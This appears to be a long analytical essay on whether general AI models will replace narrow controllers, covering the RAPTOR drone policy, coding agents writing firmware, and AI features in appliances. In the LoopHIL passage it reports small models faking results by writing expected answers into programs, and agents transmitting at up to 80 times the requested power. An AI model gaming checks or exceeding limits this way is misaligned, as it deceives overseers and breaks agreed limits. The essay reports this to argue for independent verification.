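Quadrotors normally use a chain of classical controllers for position, speed, tilt and turning rate. Engineers often have to retune it after changing the propellers or battery type. Neural policies have had a similar problem because developers usually train each one for a single aircraft. Training one policy on many simulated aircraft helps, but a policy with no memory cannot identify which one it is flying, so its commands have to be conservative enough for the weakest aircraft even when it is controlling a powerful one.

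RAPTOR's policy does have a memory, and uses it to work out how the aircraft responds. Eschmann and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors weighing between 20 grams and 5 kilograms. Maximum thrust ranged from 1.5 to 5 times the aircraft's weight, and the size, inertia and motor delays also varied within realistic limits.
2. They trained a separate "teacher" policy for each one by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a score. The teachers could see things that real sensors would miss, such as the exact motor speeds and the force of the wind. All 1,000 learned to fly well.
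3. They distilled the teachers into one "student". The student flew each simulated quadrotor without being told which it was, and at every step the teacher for that aircraft supplied the correct motor commands. Training adjusted the student's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its commands and the teacher's.

The teachers flew for the first ten of the 1,000 rounds in the third stage. The student flew the rest, so it also learned what to do in the awkward positions its own mistakes produced. The teachers took about 34 hours to train on a laptop, and the student took another 1.9 hours. The team had first tried to train a single policy with memory directly by reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would work.

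In each cycle, the finished policy computes:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

u(t) = g(h(t))

x(t) is a list of 22 numbers: the aircraft's position, orientation, speed and turning rate, plus the last four motor commands. h(t) is the policy's memory, which has 16 numbers, and u(t) contains the four new motor commands. Training fixes the functions f and g, so only the memory changes in flight.

The sum of past errors in a PID formula is a simple memory of the same kind. RAPTOR's memory can hold more because it combines past commands with their effects. For example, if doubling a motor command quadruples the acceleration, the policy can infer how thrust depends on the command. To test whether the memory contained such information, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the memory's 16 numbers. On flights they had not used for fitting,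 the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in that ratio.

### How well RAPTOR flies

The ten real quadrotors weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. They had different motors, propellers and control software, and one had a flexible frame, which the training had not included. The policy ran on their own microcontrollers and used less than 10% of the processing power of even the weakest one. Eschmann and colleagues trained it for 100 Hz, but it can also run at 400 Hz, with its memory advancing only on every fourth cycle, according to the project's code page (rl-tools, *A Foundation Policy for Quadrotor Control*).

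On a figure-eight course lasting 5.5 seconds per lap, RAPTOR's average error across the aircraft was 0.20 metres. The most informative comparison is with an earlier policy that the team trained specifically for the Crazyflie drone. On that drone, RAPTOR's error was 0.19 metres and the dedicated policy's was 0.17, or 0.19 and 0.15 counting only horizontal error. RAPTOR was therefore somewhat less accurate than the dedicated policy, though it did better than two other neural policies on the same course. These comparisons do not include a classical controller carefully tuned for each of the ten aircraft.

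The team also tried to upset the policy:

- They hit a hovering drone from below, which tilted it by more than 90 degrees. It lost height but recovered.
- They rested a tool on top of a drone in flight. The policy compensated for the weight and returned to the correct height.
- They replaced up to three two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. The drone still followed its course, although every simulated quadrotor in training had four matching motors and propellers.
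- They switched the policy on in mid-air at 4.5 metres a second, when its memory was empty, and it brought the drone under control.

Outdoors, a larger quadrotor flew at up to 10 metres a second in strong wind and hovered with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles attached.

The policy performed worse when an aircraft differed too much from those in training. It kept control of a simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, above the training limit of 5, but made large errors in height. It also follows fast courses less accurately than it might because it receives only the current target, not the route ahead.

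The policy's dependence on accurate, prompt speed measurements is a more serious limit. Some of the drones bobbed slowly, and the team reproduced this in simulation by delaying the speed readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Adding accelerometer data greatly reduced the problem. *REFLEX* notes that a hard collision can also corrupt the position and speed estimates that RAPTOR and similar policies use.

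PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, now includes RAPTOR as an experimental module. PX4's *RAPTOR* reports no crashes in its developers' tests, but recommends that new users start with a spring-loaded switch that returns the drone to a conventional mode when released. If no new target arrives within 200 milliseconds, the policy holds the drone where it is. Missing a target update is much less dangerous than missing a motor command, because the fast loop keeps running in the meantime.

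### A network for one aircraft, and a policy on a workstation

PX4 also has a more general module for neural controllers, into which developers can load their own network. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, tested this approach with a network of about 3,200 parameters on a 1.2-kilogram quadrotor. The network replaced the whole chain of classical controllers during flight, but the team used the conventional mode for take-off and landing.

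The loop ran at 650 Hz, which allows 1,538 microseconds per cycle. The network took about 93 microseconds, and the complete calculation, including preparing the inputs and outputs, took about 138. This left more than 90% of the cycle unused, although these are measured times and not a guaranteed worst case.

Hegre and colleagues weighed the aircraft, estimated its inertia and measured its thrust before training the network in simulation. PX4's *Neural Networks* recommends training a new network for a different vehicle. RAPTOR avoids this measuring and retraining with an even smaller network, so a controller that adapts to many aircraft does not necessarily need a more expensive chip. But Eschmann and colleagues describe a rival adaptive controller with 114,872 parameters that they could not run on any of their ten quadrotors without adding a more powerful computer.

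Vision needs much more powerful hardware. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) trained a policy that flies a quadrotor to the place where a given photograph was taken. The policy interprets images using a version of DINOv3, Meta's vision foundation model, with about 20 million parameters. It runs at 50 Hz on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that weighs roughly ten times as much as the 210-gram quadrotor in the team's simulator. The workstation receives video from the drone by radio and sends back the desired thrust and turning rates, which a controller on the aircraft converts into motor commands.

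The drone reached its destination in 21 of 25 real flights. The policy took a median of 1.06 milliseconds per image, which would fit within a 500 Hz cycle, but the video also arrived with varying delays, and the system lost 30.51% of the frames. The policy still worked because it has a memory and the control loop on the aircraft did not depend on the video. Controlling each motor over the same connection would have been much riskier.

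### General across machines or across tasks

Eschmann and colleagues call RAPTOR a foundation policy because they trained it on a very broad range of quadrotors and it adapts to new ones from recent experience. It fits the usual definition of a foundation model only loosely, because its only task is to fly a quadrotor to a target position or along a course. By contrast, the large model in Helix can interpret thousands of instructions, but Figure trained it with one type of robot.

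| Controller | Parameters | Commands per second | Where it runs | What it can vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 2,084 | 100–400 | Microcontroller on the drone | The aircraft |
| Hegre and colleagues' network | About 3,200 | 650 | Microcontroller on the drone | The target position |
| Nascivera and colleagues' policy | More than 20 million | 50 | Workstation | The destination and building |
| Helix, fast network | 80 million | 200 | Graphics processor in the robot | The movement |
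| Helix, slow model | 7 billion | 7–9 | Graphics processor in the robot | The instruction and objects |

The ability to control many different machines adds little surplus capability. The RAPTOR controller on one drone could also fly a different quadrotor, which is of no use to the drone's owner, but it cannot read a message or write a letter. A model that handles many different tasks needs knowledge of language and the world, which takes billions of parameters in Helix and brings far more surplus capability.

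RAPTOR could displace classical controllers and the work of tuning a controller for each aircraft. A maker of water heaters could copy the method by simulating 1,000 tanks that differ in size, heating element and insulation, and distilling their controllers into one small policy. The same firmware would then work on every model in the range, and could adjust when limescale made the element less efficient.

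The savings would probably be modest for a water heater, whose PID formula is easy to tune. A company that sells motor controllers for other manufacturers' pumps and fans would save more, since it cannot know which pump or fan each customer will attach. But industrial controllers that tune their own PID gains have existed for decades, and a learned policy would have to outperform those as well.

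## General models that build narrow controllers

RAPTOR used 1,000 teacher policies to train one small student, and only the student runs on the drone's microcontroller. A manufacturer can similarly use a general model once, while designing the product. This is the main alternative to replacing narrow controllers with general models. The device ships with cheap, narrow code and no surplus capability, and the manufacturer still avoids much of the engineering work that makes narrow controllers expensive.

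### Writing and testing firmware

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files, running programs and reading the results. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, gave such agents plain-text descriptions of five control tasks for an ESP32 microcontroller. One task is a close relative of the water heater. The firmware must heat a chamber below 47°C, stop above 52°C, and stop early if the temperature is already rising between 50°C and 52°C. It must also switch the heater off if the sensor's readings stop or make no sense. The agent works in a loop:

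1. It reads the description and writes tests for the required behaviour.
2. It writes the firmware and compiles it, which translates it into instructions for the chip.
3. It runs the firmware on a simulated ESP32 connected to a simulated chamber.
4. It reads the results, corrects the firmware or the tests, and tries again.
5. When it judges the firmware ready, it submits it once to hidden tests.

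The loop matters because controllers that a language model writes in one try often crash, break safety rules or fail at the task, as *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) notes. With the loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 14 of 15 attempts. A model with 27 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own graphics card, passed in 9, and models with 9 billion parameters or fewer passed in at most 2.

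*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly newer models on 598 tasks with simulated chips, sensors and displays. When the agents could only compile their firmware, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when they ran. In one task, the firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading stayed at zero, which looked right because a sensor indoors normally detects no ultraviolet. The agent found the mistake only when it could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and see that the reading did not change. With tests of this kind, the average pass rate rose to 89.1%. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2% for about three cents per task.

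Zhao and colleagues then loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards. All 30 that had passed in simulation worked, and 29 of the 30 that had failed showed the same bug as in simulation. The exception worked only because its board had a copy of a compass chip that was less strict than the original. Thirty successes out of thirty is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. When agents failed despite having the simulator, they had most often overlooked a bug visible in their own test output (43% of failures) or tried only normal inputs (35%).

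Real hardware is harder to program when several devices have to work together. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could build radio links from physical parts. In the hardest task, the agent wrote firmware for a tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal, and a commercial receiver had to accept the data. If the tag's timer is half a percent off, the firmware still compiles and runs without errors, but the receiver rejects every packet. One of the six models succeeded with ordinary coding tools, and five succeeded when they also had expert notes, automatic checks and tools for controlling the equipment and taking measurements. Over all four tasks, this additional support raised the number of completed runs from 13 of 24 to 19 of 24. A run with ordinary tools typically took under five minutes and cost $0.39.

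Success on the hardest task fell back to one in six when Shah and colleagues also asked for lower power consumption. The extra work used up time, and each change to save power could disrupt the timing. The same problem could arise in product design, where firmware nearly always has to meet several requirements at once.

In seven of their eight runs with ordinary tools, the two smallest models also reported results that the hardware did not support, sometimes by writing the expected answer into the program. Without enforced limits, agents transmitted at up to 80 times the requested power. A manufacturer would therefore have to check an agent's work with instruments the agent does not control.

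Most of these tasks combine a simple control loop with some supervisory logic. Programs that coordinate more equipment are much harder to write. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested how well language models could program the computers that run factory machinery, using simulated plants. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which more parts of the system depend on each other. Newer models would probably do better, and a household appliance is closer to the easy cases anyway.

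### Designing a control law

The control law is the rule inside the loop that turns readings into commands, such as the water heater's PID formula. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, had language models design one for a real tractor. The controller was a neural network with 253 parameters that adjusted the steering 20 times a second. Normally a developer would train such a network. Here GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the parameters directly:

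1. Oksanen described the tractor, its steering delay, the network's inputs and outputs, and the relevant control theory.
2. The language model worked out how the tractor would respond and proposed a value for each parameter.
3. A simulator drove the tractor with those values and returned the errors.
4. The language model adjusted the values, with a limit of 25 simulated evaluations.

Each model wrote one controller from scratch and repaired another that had been trained for a tractor with faster steering. In November 2026 the four resulting controllers were tested in turn with others on a 2.8-kilometre course across a sloping field, and the operator in the cab never had to intervene. The best of the four had a typical sideways error of 19.8 centimetres and the worst 27.8. Pure pursuit, a standard method that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead, had an error of 18.5 centimetres.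 A network that Oksanen trained by reinforcement learning had the smallest error, at 12.6 centimetres.

The ranking deserves little weight, because every controller made its largest errors at the same places on the course. Neither the language models' controllers nor pure pursuit had an integral term to remove the steady drift caused by the slope. More importantly, designs made with 25 simulated evaluations worked on a heavy machine, while training took 20 million simulated steps. Feedback was still important, since Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the network in only two of ten tries when it had no simulator.

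The two controllers written from scratch used only about 50 of the 253 parameters, arranged much as a control engineer would arrange a classical design. For an appliance, having the model write an ordinary program would be simpler still. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude models an hour to write each controller as a single readable file, with no neural networks, for 13 simulated systems. Every attempt at landing a simple spacecraft succeeded. Walking robots were much harder. The models matched a policy trained by reinforcement learning in one of nine sessions for a one-legged robot, and in three of nine each for a two-legged walker and a humanoid.

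Most of these successful controllers failed when conditions changed. All three humanoid controllers failed when the robot's motors were 20% weaker. When Wei and colleagues included such changes in the requirements, two of nine sessions produced a humanoid controller that met every requirement. No session produced one that could withstand a hard push, although a policy trained on varied simulations could. An agent designs for the conditions it is given, so a water heater's specification would have to include limescale, low voltage and an ageing sensor.

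*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff. A language model's search produced short, readable control programs that earned less reward on average than neural networks but scored better on safety measures. A manufacturer may well accept that tradeoff for a product it has to inspect and maintain for years.

### Teaching a tiny recognizer

For recognizers, the expensive part is usually the labelled data, which a general model can supply:

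1. The manufacturer collects unlabelled pictures or sounds, preferably through the product's own sensor.
2. The general model labels them, or produces outputs for a small network to imitate.
3. People check a sample, because the small network will learn the teacher's mistakes too.
4. Engineers train the small network, quantize it and test it on examples that people have labelled.
5. Only the small network goes into the product.

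Wilson (2026), in *TinyVLM*, distilled CLIP, OpenAI's model of pictures and text, into a network of 1.3 million parameters. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers, which point in similar directions if the phrase describes the picture. Wilson's small network handles only the pictures. CLIP computes the lists for the phrases at design time, and the device stores them in flash. To classify a picture, the chip calculates a score for each category c and picks the highest:

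score(c) = (e · t_c) / (|e| × |t_c|)

e is the picture's list and t_c is the stored list for the category. Eighty categories with 128 one-byte numbers each take up 10 kilobytes, and the manufacturer can add another category by sending 128 more bytes, with no retraining.

The small network is much less accurate than CLIP. In Wilson's provisional results, it correctly identified 51.6% of food photographs, against CLIP's 83.7%, and 38.2% of everyday objects, against 56.4%. A refrigerator camera that misidentified half the food would be useless, so its maker would have to train the network further on a fixed list of foods. On a MAX78000 chip, Wilson measured a speed of more than 1,000 pictures a second, at 16 microjoules each. That is about a millionth of the energy that a 3-billion-parameter model needed on a Jetson. But the picture network takes up 892 kilobytes and the chip has only 512 kilobytes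 of flash, so the measurement may apply to a more compressed version.

Networks smaller than Wilson's can also benefit from a teacher. *TinySSL* (2026) describes an image network with 386,000 parameters that learned from a larger pretrained one. The small network reached about 93% of the score that ordinary training with labels achieved, and did far better than networks of its size pretrained without a teacher.

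For speech, a general model can produce the recordings as well as the labels. In *SynTTS-Commands*, Gan and Li (2025) used a speech synthesizer to create a whole collection of English and Chinese commands. Small recognizers trained on it scored up to 99.5% in English and 98% in Chinese. These scores need confirming with recordings of real customers, who mumble, shout and talk over the television.

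Tussa and colleagues tried to allow for some of this when they built their earpiece's wake-word detector. Besides the wake phrase, they synthesized short unrelated phrases and clipped fragments such as "hey d-", so that the detector would learn not to respond to half a phrase. The detector was good enough for early prototypes on the earpiece's microcontroller, but the team still planned to add recordings of real users.

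### The break-even volume

Whether design-time use wins for a given product depends on how many units the manufacturer sells. Let F be the fixed cost of a design and c its unit cost, with n for the narrow design and g for the general one. If the company sells N units:

1. The narrow design costs F_n + c_n × N in total.
2. The general design costs F_g + c_g × N.
3. Setting the totals equal and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

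N* = (F_n − F_g) / (c_g − c_n)

If the general design costs less to develop but more to build, it is cheaper below N* and the narrow design is cheaper above it. This formula assumes that both designs do the job equally well, whereas Thompson and Spanuth's condition weighs speed against price.

Suppose a narrow controller costs $500,000 to develop, while adapting a general model costs $50,000 but adds $5 of parts to each device. N* is then $450,000 / $5, or 90,000 units. If AI cuts the cost of developing the narrow controller to $100,000, N* falls to 10,000. The other rows show what happens if AI also makes the general design cheaper to develop, or if parts become cheaper. All the figures are invented.

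| Narrow design, fixed cost | General design, fixed cost | Extra parts per device | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $5 | 90,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $5 | 10,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $5 | 18,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $1 | 50,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 | 100,000 |

In this example, cutting the cost of narrow design fivefold reduces the break-even volume ninefold, from 90,000 units to 10,000. This is because the volume depends on the gap between the two fixed costs, which shrinks from $450,000 to $50,000. To bring the volume back to 90,000, the cost of the extra parts would have to fall from $5 per unit to about 56 cents.

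The formula also covers cloud models if c_g includes the cost of the calls. Ten years of requests from one water heater came to $14.60 at constant prices, or $1.86 if prices keep falling. If a narrow design costs $100,000 and there are no other extra parts, the break-even volume is about 3,400 units at constant prices and 27,000 at falling prices.

For now, the cost of designing a narrow controller seems to be falling faster than the cost of the extra parts a general model needs. Any manufacturer can already use an agent that completes a firmware task for three cents, while the memory shortage has made the parts for a general model more expensive. But the agent's fee is a minor part of a product's fixed cost. People still have to write the specification, test real devices and obtain safety approval, and those costs will fall more slowly.

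Better software can also reduce the need for extra parts. The first version of *Oído*, a speech recognizer for a $5 microcontroller, took about twice as long as the speech to process it. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez redesigned the model to suit the chip's memory. On the same hardware, it now finishes within half a second of the speaker stopping. *Oído* is narrow, but small general models could improve in the same way. If one eventually fits on a chip the product already contains, c_g − c_n approaches zero and the general design becomes cheaper at any volume, as long as it costs less to develop.

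### What a $3 saving is worth

A computer engineer who commented on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* preferred microcontrollers to small Linux computers because they are simpler and about $3 cheaper per device. The engineer expected teams to cut general AI down for the same reasons. The $3 saving matters more when a company sells more units.

At $3 per device, a product that sells a million units involves $3 million, which would pay for a great deal of engineering, while one that sells 5,000 involves only $15,000, perhaps a month of an engineer's time. Cutting a model down takes effort that a cheap general model would save, so a small company might reasonably ship the larger model and move on to its next product.

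AI weakens this reply by doing some of the cutting down. In *AutoMCU* (2026), language-model agents propose small networks for a given task and chip. Before training, software rejects any network that exceeds the chip's memory. The results for the remaining networks guide the next proposals. If such tools work well, even a small company could afford a narrow model.

When the post's author described the choice as a way to save money, the engineer answered that it was about "competent engineering". In the engineer's view, a model that carries its own thoughts from one step to the next is hard to debug, because nobody can reconstruct what led to a failure. A team that accepts this argument would choose narrow code for any part of a device that controls hardware, even below the break-even volume.

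### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

A general model can build a narrow controller at design time only if someone can describe the task before the product ships. That is easy for "keep the water at 60°C" and possible for a list of a hundred foods. But no one can describe in advance everything an owner might ask a household robot to do, or a request such as "my mother is staying until Thursday and likes a bath after the late film".

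A language model can write a robot's program from an instruction in one pass, but *SimEX* (2026) points out that the result often depends on carefully designed functions that people have supplied for seeing, planning and grasping. Many developers therefore keep the general model running during the task. In Li, Chi and colleagues' *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), a coding agent looks at the scene, runs a short program, checks the result and writes the next program. It succeeded in 37.8% of attempts on a simulated benchmark, more than any officially verified system before it. Progress is fast. Wei and colleagues cite internal tests by Anthropic in which success in simulation rose from 27.6% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2. In such systems, the general model works in the supervisory layer, and conventional software handles the fast control loops below it.

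Even open-ended tasks have recurring parts that can become narrow code. Li and colleagues' agent saves what it has learned as reusable programs. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) mentions a project whose agent writes a shared code library that then makes every decision without a model. An appliance maker could collect the requests that its menus failed to handle, have a general model write rules for the common ones, and send out the rules as a firmware update. Requests that occur only once would still need a general model when the owner makes them.

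## What appliance makers put in their products

In products on sale in 2025 and 2026, general models mostly interpret speech or recognize food, usually in the cloud, while narrow controllers run the compressors, motors and heaters. None of the products below has a general model in its control loop, although manufacturers use the word "AI" for features at every layer.

### "AI" in washing machines, cooktops and fans

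In laundry machines, "AI" often means a sensor and a rule for choosing a program. LG says the AI Wash function in its 2025 washers detects the weight of the load and selects a wash pattern. Its dryers adjust their speed to the weight, fabric and humidity. Samsung introduced a refrigerator in 2025 whose "AI algorithm" predicts temperature changes inside and helps adjust the cooling mode. These functions pick a mode for the control loop to carry out. A lookup table or a small trained model would be enough for any of them.

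Similar functions have begun to appear in cheaper appliances that have only an ordinary microcontroller. *AI가전, 중소·생활가전까지 확산…싸고 가벼운 AI 칩 수요 커진다* (류, 2026) reports that Cuckoo, a Korean maker of kitchen appliances, sells an induction cooktop with a Renesas microcontroller that analyses sound and vibration to detect pots boiling over, then adjusts the heat. Cuckoo has mass-produced the cooktop since late 2025. The detection replaces monitoring that the cook used to do, while the firmware still drives the heating coil.

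Himpel makes a bathroom fan with a microcontroller from ABOV Semiconductor that listens continuously for spoken commands and interprets them on the chip, without a cloud connection. The fan has an "AI+" certificate from the Korean Standards Association, so an official AI label doesn't show that a product uses a general model. According to 류, microcontrollers for appliances cost a few hundred to a few thousand won each in bulk (roughly 20 cents to a few dollars), so a manufacturer can add a small speech recognizer without raising the product's price much.

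LG has designed its own appliance chip, the DQ-C. It replaced microcontrollers that LG had bought from chip companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expansion of On-Device AI Chip 'DQ-C' for Home Appliances*. Evertiq's *LG Electronics expands home appliance AI chip range* lists its functions as AI control, voice recognition and driving the display. LG installed more than a million of these chips in 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, and expects to install several million in 2026, as 이 (2026) reports in *LG전자, 가전용 칩 '100만개' 돌파…반도체로 가전 영토 넓힌다*. More than 100 models of washers, dryers, air conditioners and other appliances now contain the chip.

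Those shipments are real, but they are of a chip that replaced another processor, and none of the listed jobs requires a general model. Any of these manufacturers may also have used a general model at design time.

### A refrigerator that sends pictures to the cloud

Samsung's Family Hub refrigerator is a clearer case of a general model in a shipped appliance. It uses a camera to track what people put in and take out, and keeps a list of its contents. Samsung says earlier versions could recognize, on the device itself, up to 37 kinds of fresh food and 50 kinds of packaged food that it had registered in advance. In 2026 the company added Google's general model Gemini. A Samsung representative told Tom's Guide (*'2026 could be a tipping point' for the smart kitchen*) that the camera system used to match foods against its own database and now draws on data in the cloud.

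The new refrigerator went on sale in South Korea in March 2026, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Now Manages Ingredients* reported. SamMobile (2026) gives prices of about $3,100 and $3,900, depending on screen size. On May 11, Samsung began sending the feature to refrigerators that American customers already owned (Samsung, 2026). The cloud model identifies foods beyond the 40 items that the refrigerator already recognizes, and text recognition helps identify packaged foods.

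The wording of Samsung's announcement suggests that the old recognizer is still in use and that Gemini handles what it misses. If so, the general model has extended a narrow one without displacing it. Mistakes do little harm, because the refrigerator lists unidentified food as "unknown" and the owner can correct the list by hand. The feature does not work for the freezer.

The same update included a more conversational version of Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. In one of Samsung's examples, the owner asks for round ice and Bixby turns on the existing Sphere Ice mode. In another, the owner wants a cooler refrigerator in hot weather, so Bixby asks what outdoor temperature counts as hot and creates a routine that switches on Power Cool mode at 90°F. Samsung did not name the model behind the new Bixby in its announcement, but in these examples it works in the supervisory layer, and the modes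 it selects are ordinary firmware.

### Voice assistants in homes, cars and toys

Home speakers come closest to displacement as defined earlier. Amazon began offering Alexa+, an assistant based on large language models, in the United States in 2025, and later that year Google began replacing its Assistant with Gemini on home speakers. General models are taking over from older assistants that sorted each request into one of a fixed set of commands, but those assistants ran mostly in the cloud. The speaker still has a narrow wake-word detector, and the lamp or thermostat it controls still has its own firmware.

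LG plans something similar for its home hub, ThinQ ON. *LG전자-MS, '사람처럼 대화하는' 씽큐온 만든다…끼어들기도 척척* (류, 2026) reports that LG demonstrated an assistant it had developed with Microsoft at a Microsoft event in Seoul in September 2026. People can interrupt the assistant in mid-sentence, and it responds to the new request. LG calls the technology speech-to-speech. Assistants usually need separate models to transcribe a request, choose a reply and read it aloud, but a speech-to-speech model can do all three. LG has only demonstrated the assistant so far, but if it ships in that form, it could displace narrow speech recognizers as well as command menus.

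Carmakers have been more careful about what they let a general model do. Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, but its own software still handles requests such as changing the cabin temperature and sends ChatGPT only the questions it cannot answer. Tesla introduced the chatbot Grok in its cars in July 2025 but kept its existing voice commands for controlling the car, which Grok could not do.

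Talking toys had very little software to displace, often just a chip that played recorded phrases. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, on sale in 2025, used a language model in the cloud instead. The company suspended sales that November after testers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, got the bear to discuss sex and explain how to light a match. Mattel, a much larger toymaker, announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025 but released no AI toy that year.

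### LG's planned chips and South Korea's programme

Running such models inside the appliance would take new hardware, which LG plans to develop in three grades. 류 (2026), in *LG전자, AI홈 SoC 풀 라인업 국산화…프리미엄부터 엔트리까지*, gives their target speeds in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second:

| Grade | Target | Planned work | Planned products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 30 TOPS or more | Small language models, models that combine pictures and text, gesture recognition | Home hubs, service robots, smart mirrors, security cameras |
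| Midrange | 10 TOPS | Several AI functions together, at lower cost and power | Not specified |
| Entry | 1.5 TOPS | Core functions at low cost and power | Refrigerators, washing machines, ovens, wall panels, switches |

LG intends to put language models in hubs and robots, and cheaper chips in the appliances themselves. 류 explains that powerful chips in every appliance would raise costs, electricity use and heat. LG also wants its ThinQ software to coordinate cooling, cooking and laundry across several machines, so a general model in the hub could supervise the appliances while a narrow controller runs each one.

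The speed ratings are a poor guide to which chips can run a language model. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even the entry chip, at 1.5 trillion operations a second (1.5 TOPS), could in theory run a billion-parameter model at 750 tokens a second. Memory is the main obstacle, as it is for other cheap hardware. LG plans a high-bandwidth memory system for the premium chip, so the amount and speed of the entry chip's memory will be better evidence of its purpose than its TOPS figure.

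In June 2026, South Korea's government announced 90.1 billion won (about $60 million) over 54 months to help develop appliance chips that run AI without a cloud or internet connection (김, 2026, *'스스로 생각하는 냉장고·청소기' 만든다 …정부, 국산 칩에 900억 승부수*). Samsung, LG, Google and Amazon are competing in the smart home market, and the government wants Korean companies to have their own chips and software for it.

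The money is part of a wider 800.2 billion won programme for cars, appliances, robots and defence. The state contributes about 511 billion won and the companies that will use the chips pay the rest, as 전 (2026) reports in *K-온디바이스 AI 과제, 최종 컨소시엄 확정…모빌린트·하이퍼엑셀 '두각'*. A budget dispute between ministries delayed the programme for months, and the partners were settled only at the end of August. Two start-ups, Mobilint and HyperAccel, each won one of LG's appliance projects.

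*K-온디바이스, 2030년까지 자율주행 AI칩 등 10종 개발* (장, 2026) reports that by November the ministry had a schedule for ten designs by 2030, three of them appliance chips. The ministry has moved the manufacture of one appliance chip forward by more than a year. An official said the real test would be whether manufacturers adopt the technology in their products. For now, the programme is evidence of what LG and the government expect buyers to want around 2030. A chip for running AI locally could still end up running mostly narrow models.

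### What the chip forecasts count

"TinyML" means running small trained models on very limited hardware, such as a microcontroller. ABI Research's *TinyML AI Chipset Shipments to Top 4.1 Billion by 2031* predicts growth of 37% a year and revenue of more than $7.8 billion in 2031. The forecast excludes phones, computers and other personal and work devices. If the growth starts from 2026, the forecast implies shipments of about 850 million this year.

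These numbers mostly cover chips that run narrow models. Dividing the revenue by the number of chips gives about $1.90 each, which today buys a microcontroller with far too little memory for a general language model. ABI Research expects microcontrollers to remain the most common type of chip through the decade. An earlier edition, *TinyML Inference Chipset Shipments by Use Case* (2024), lists sound processing as the main use, followed by sensor data and machine vision. The Cuckoo cooktop and the Himpel fan are typical of the products such a forecast covers.

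The predictions have also changed a lot. ABI Research's *TinyML Device Shipments to Grow to 2.5 Billion in 2030* (2021) predicted 2.5 billion shipments for 2030, up from 15.2 million in 2020. The 2024 edition predicted 5.9 billion for 2030, and the latest predicts 4.1 billion for 2031. The three may not cover the same devices, so the drop since 2024 is not necessarily a loss of confidence. ABI Research sells the underlying data from $4,500 (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2026) and markets it to chip vendors, sales teams and investors. These customers have an interest in a growing market, though that does not make the forecast wrong. Even an accurate count of chips would not show how many of them run a trained model.

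### Will makers add general models quickly?

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to add AI features quickly, because appliances of the same type do much the same job, and a conversational assistant or a camera that recognizes any food helps to sell an expensive one. The head of research and development for Samsung's appliance business argued that an appliance's value "should not be fixed at the moment of purchase", and the company delivered the May update without new hardware. Samsung also told Tom's Guide that people find deciding what to cook more stressful than cooking. Samsung has an interest in making these arguments, and it published no figures with the update on how often owners use the features. Still, Samsung and LG are spending substantial sums in the belief that buyers want them.

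The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that new AI methods spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

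Learning is also slower when errors can do serious harm. A game-playing program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars needed two decades because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that products built on general methods still need a lot of hand-written code. Social media recommendation software, for example, uses increasingly general models surrounded by something like a million lines of it.

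A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical areas but objects that the essay understates AI's impact. The argument that safety slows adoption is convincing for an appliance's control loop but much weaker for the features above it. A cooktop that misjudges its heat could start a fire, whereas a refrigerator that mistakes a lime for an avocado does no harm, so Samsung can release the feature and improve it later. As with Kumma, errors can also be expensive for the manufacturer even when the device seems harmless.

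Even where errors do little harm, Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but displacement depends on whether people use a feature as well as whether they have it. An update can give thousands of refrigerators a better assistant in a day, but Samsung has to keep the code behind the buttons as long as many owners go on pressing them.

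### How long a new design takes to reach half of homes

Anything that needs new hardware also has to wait for people to replace their appliances. Suppose refrigerators last 12 years, so that owners replace a twelfth of them each year, and that the total number stays constant. A new design with a general model inside starts with no sales, and its share rises steadily to 100% over ten years:

1. Over those ten years, its share of sales averages 50%. It therefore accounts for five years' worth of sales, or 5/12 (42%) of the refrigerators in use.
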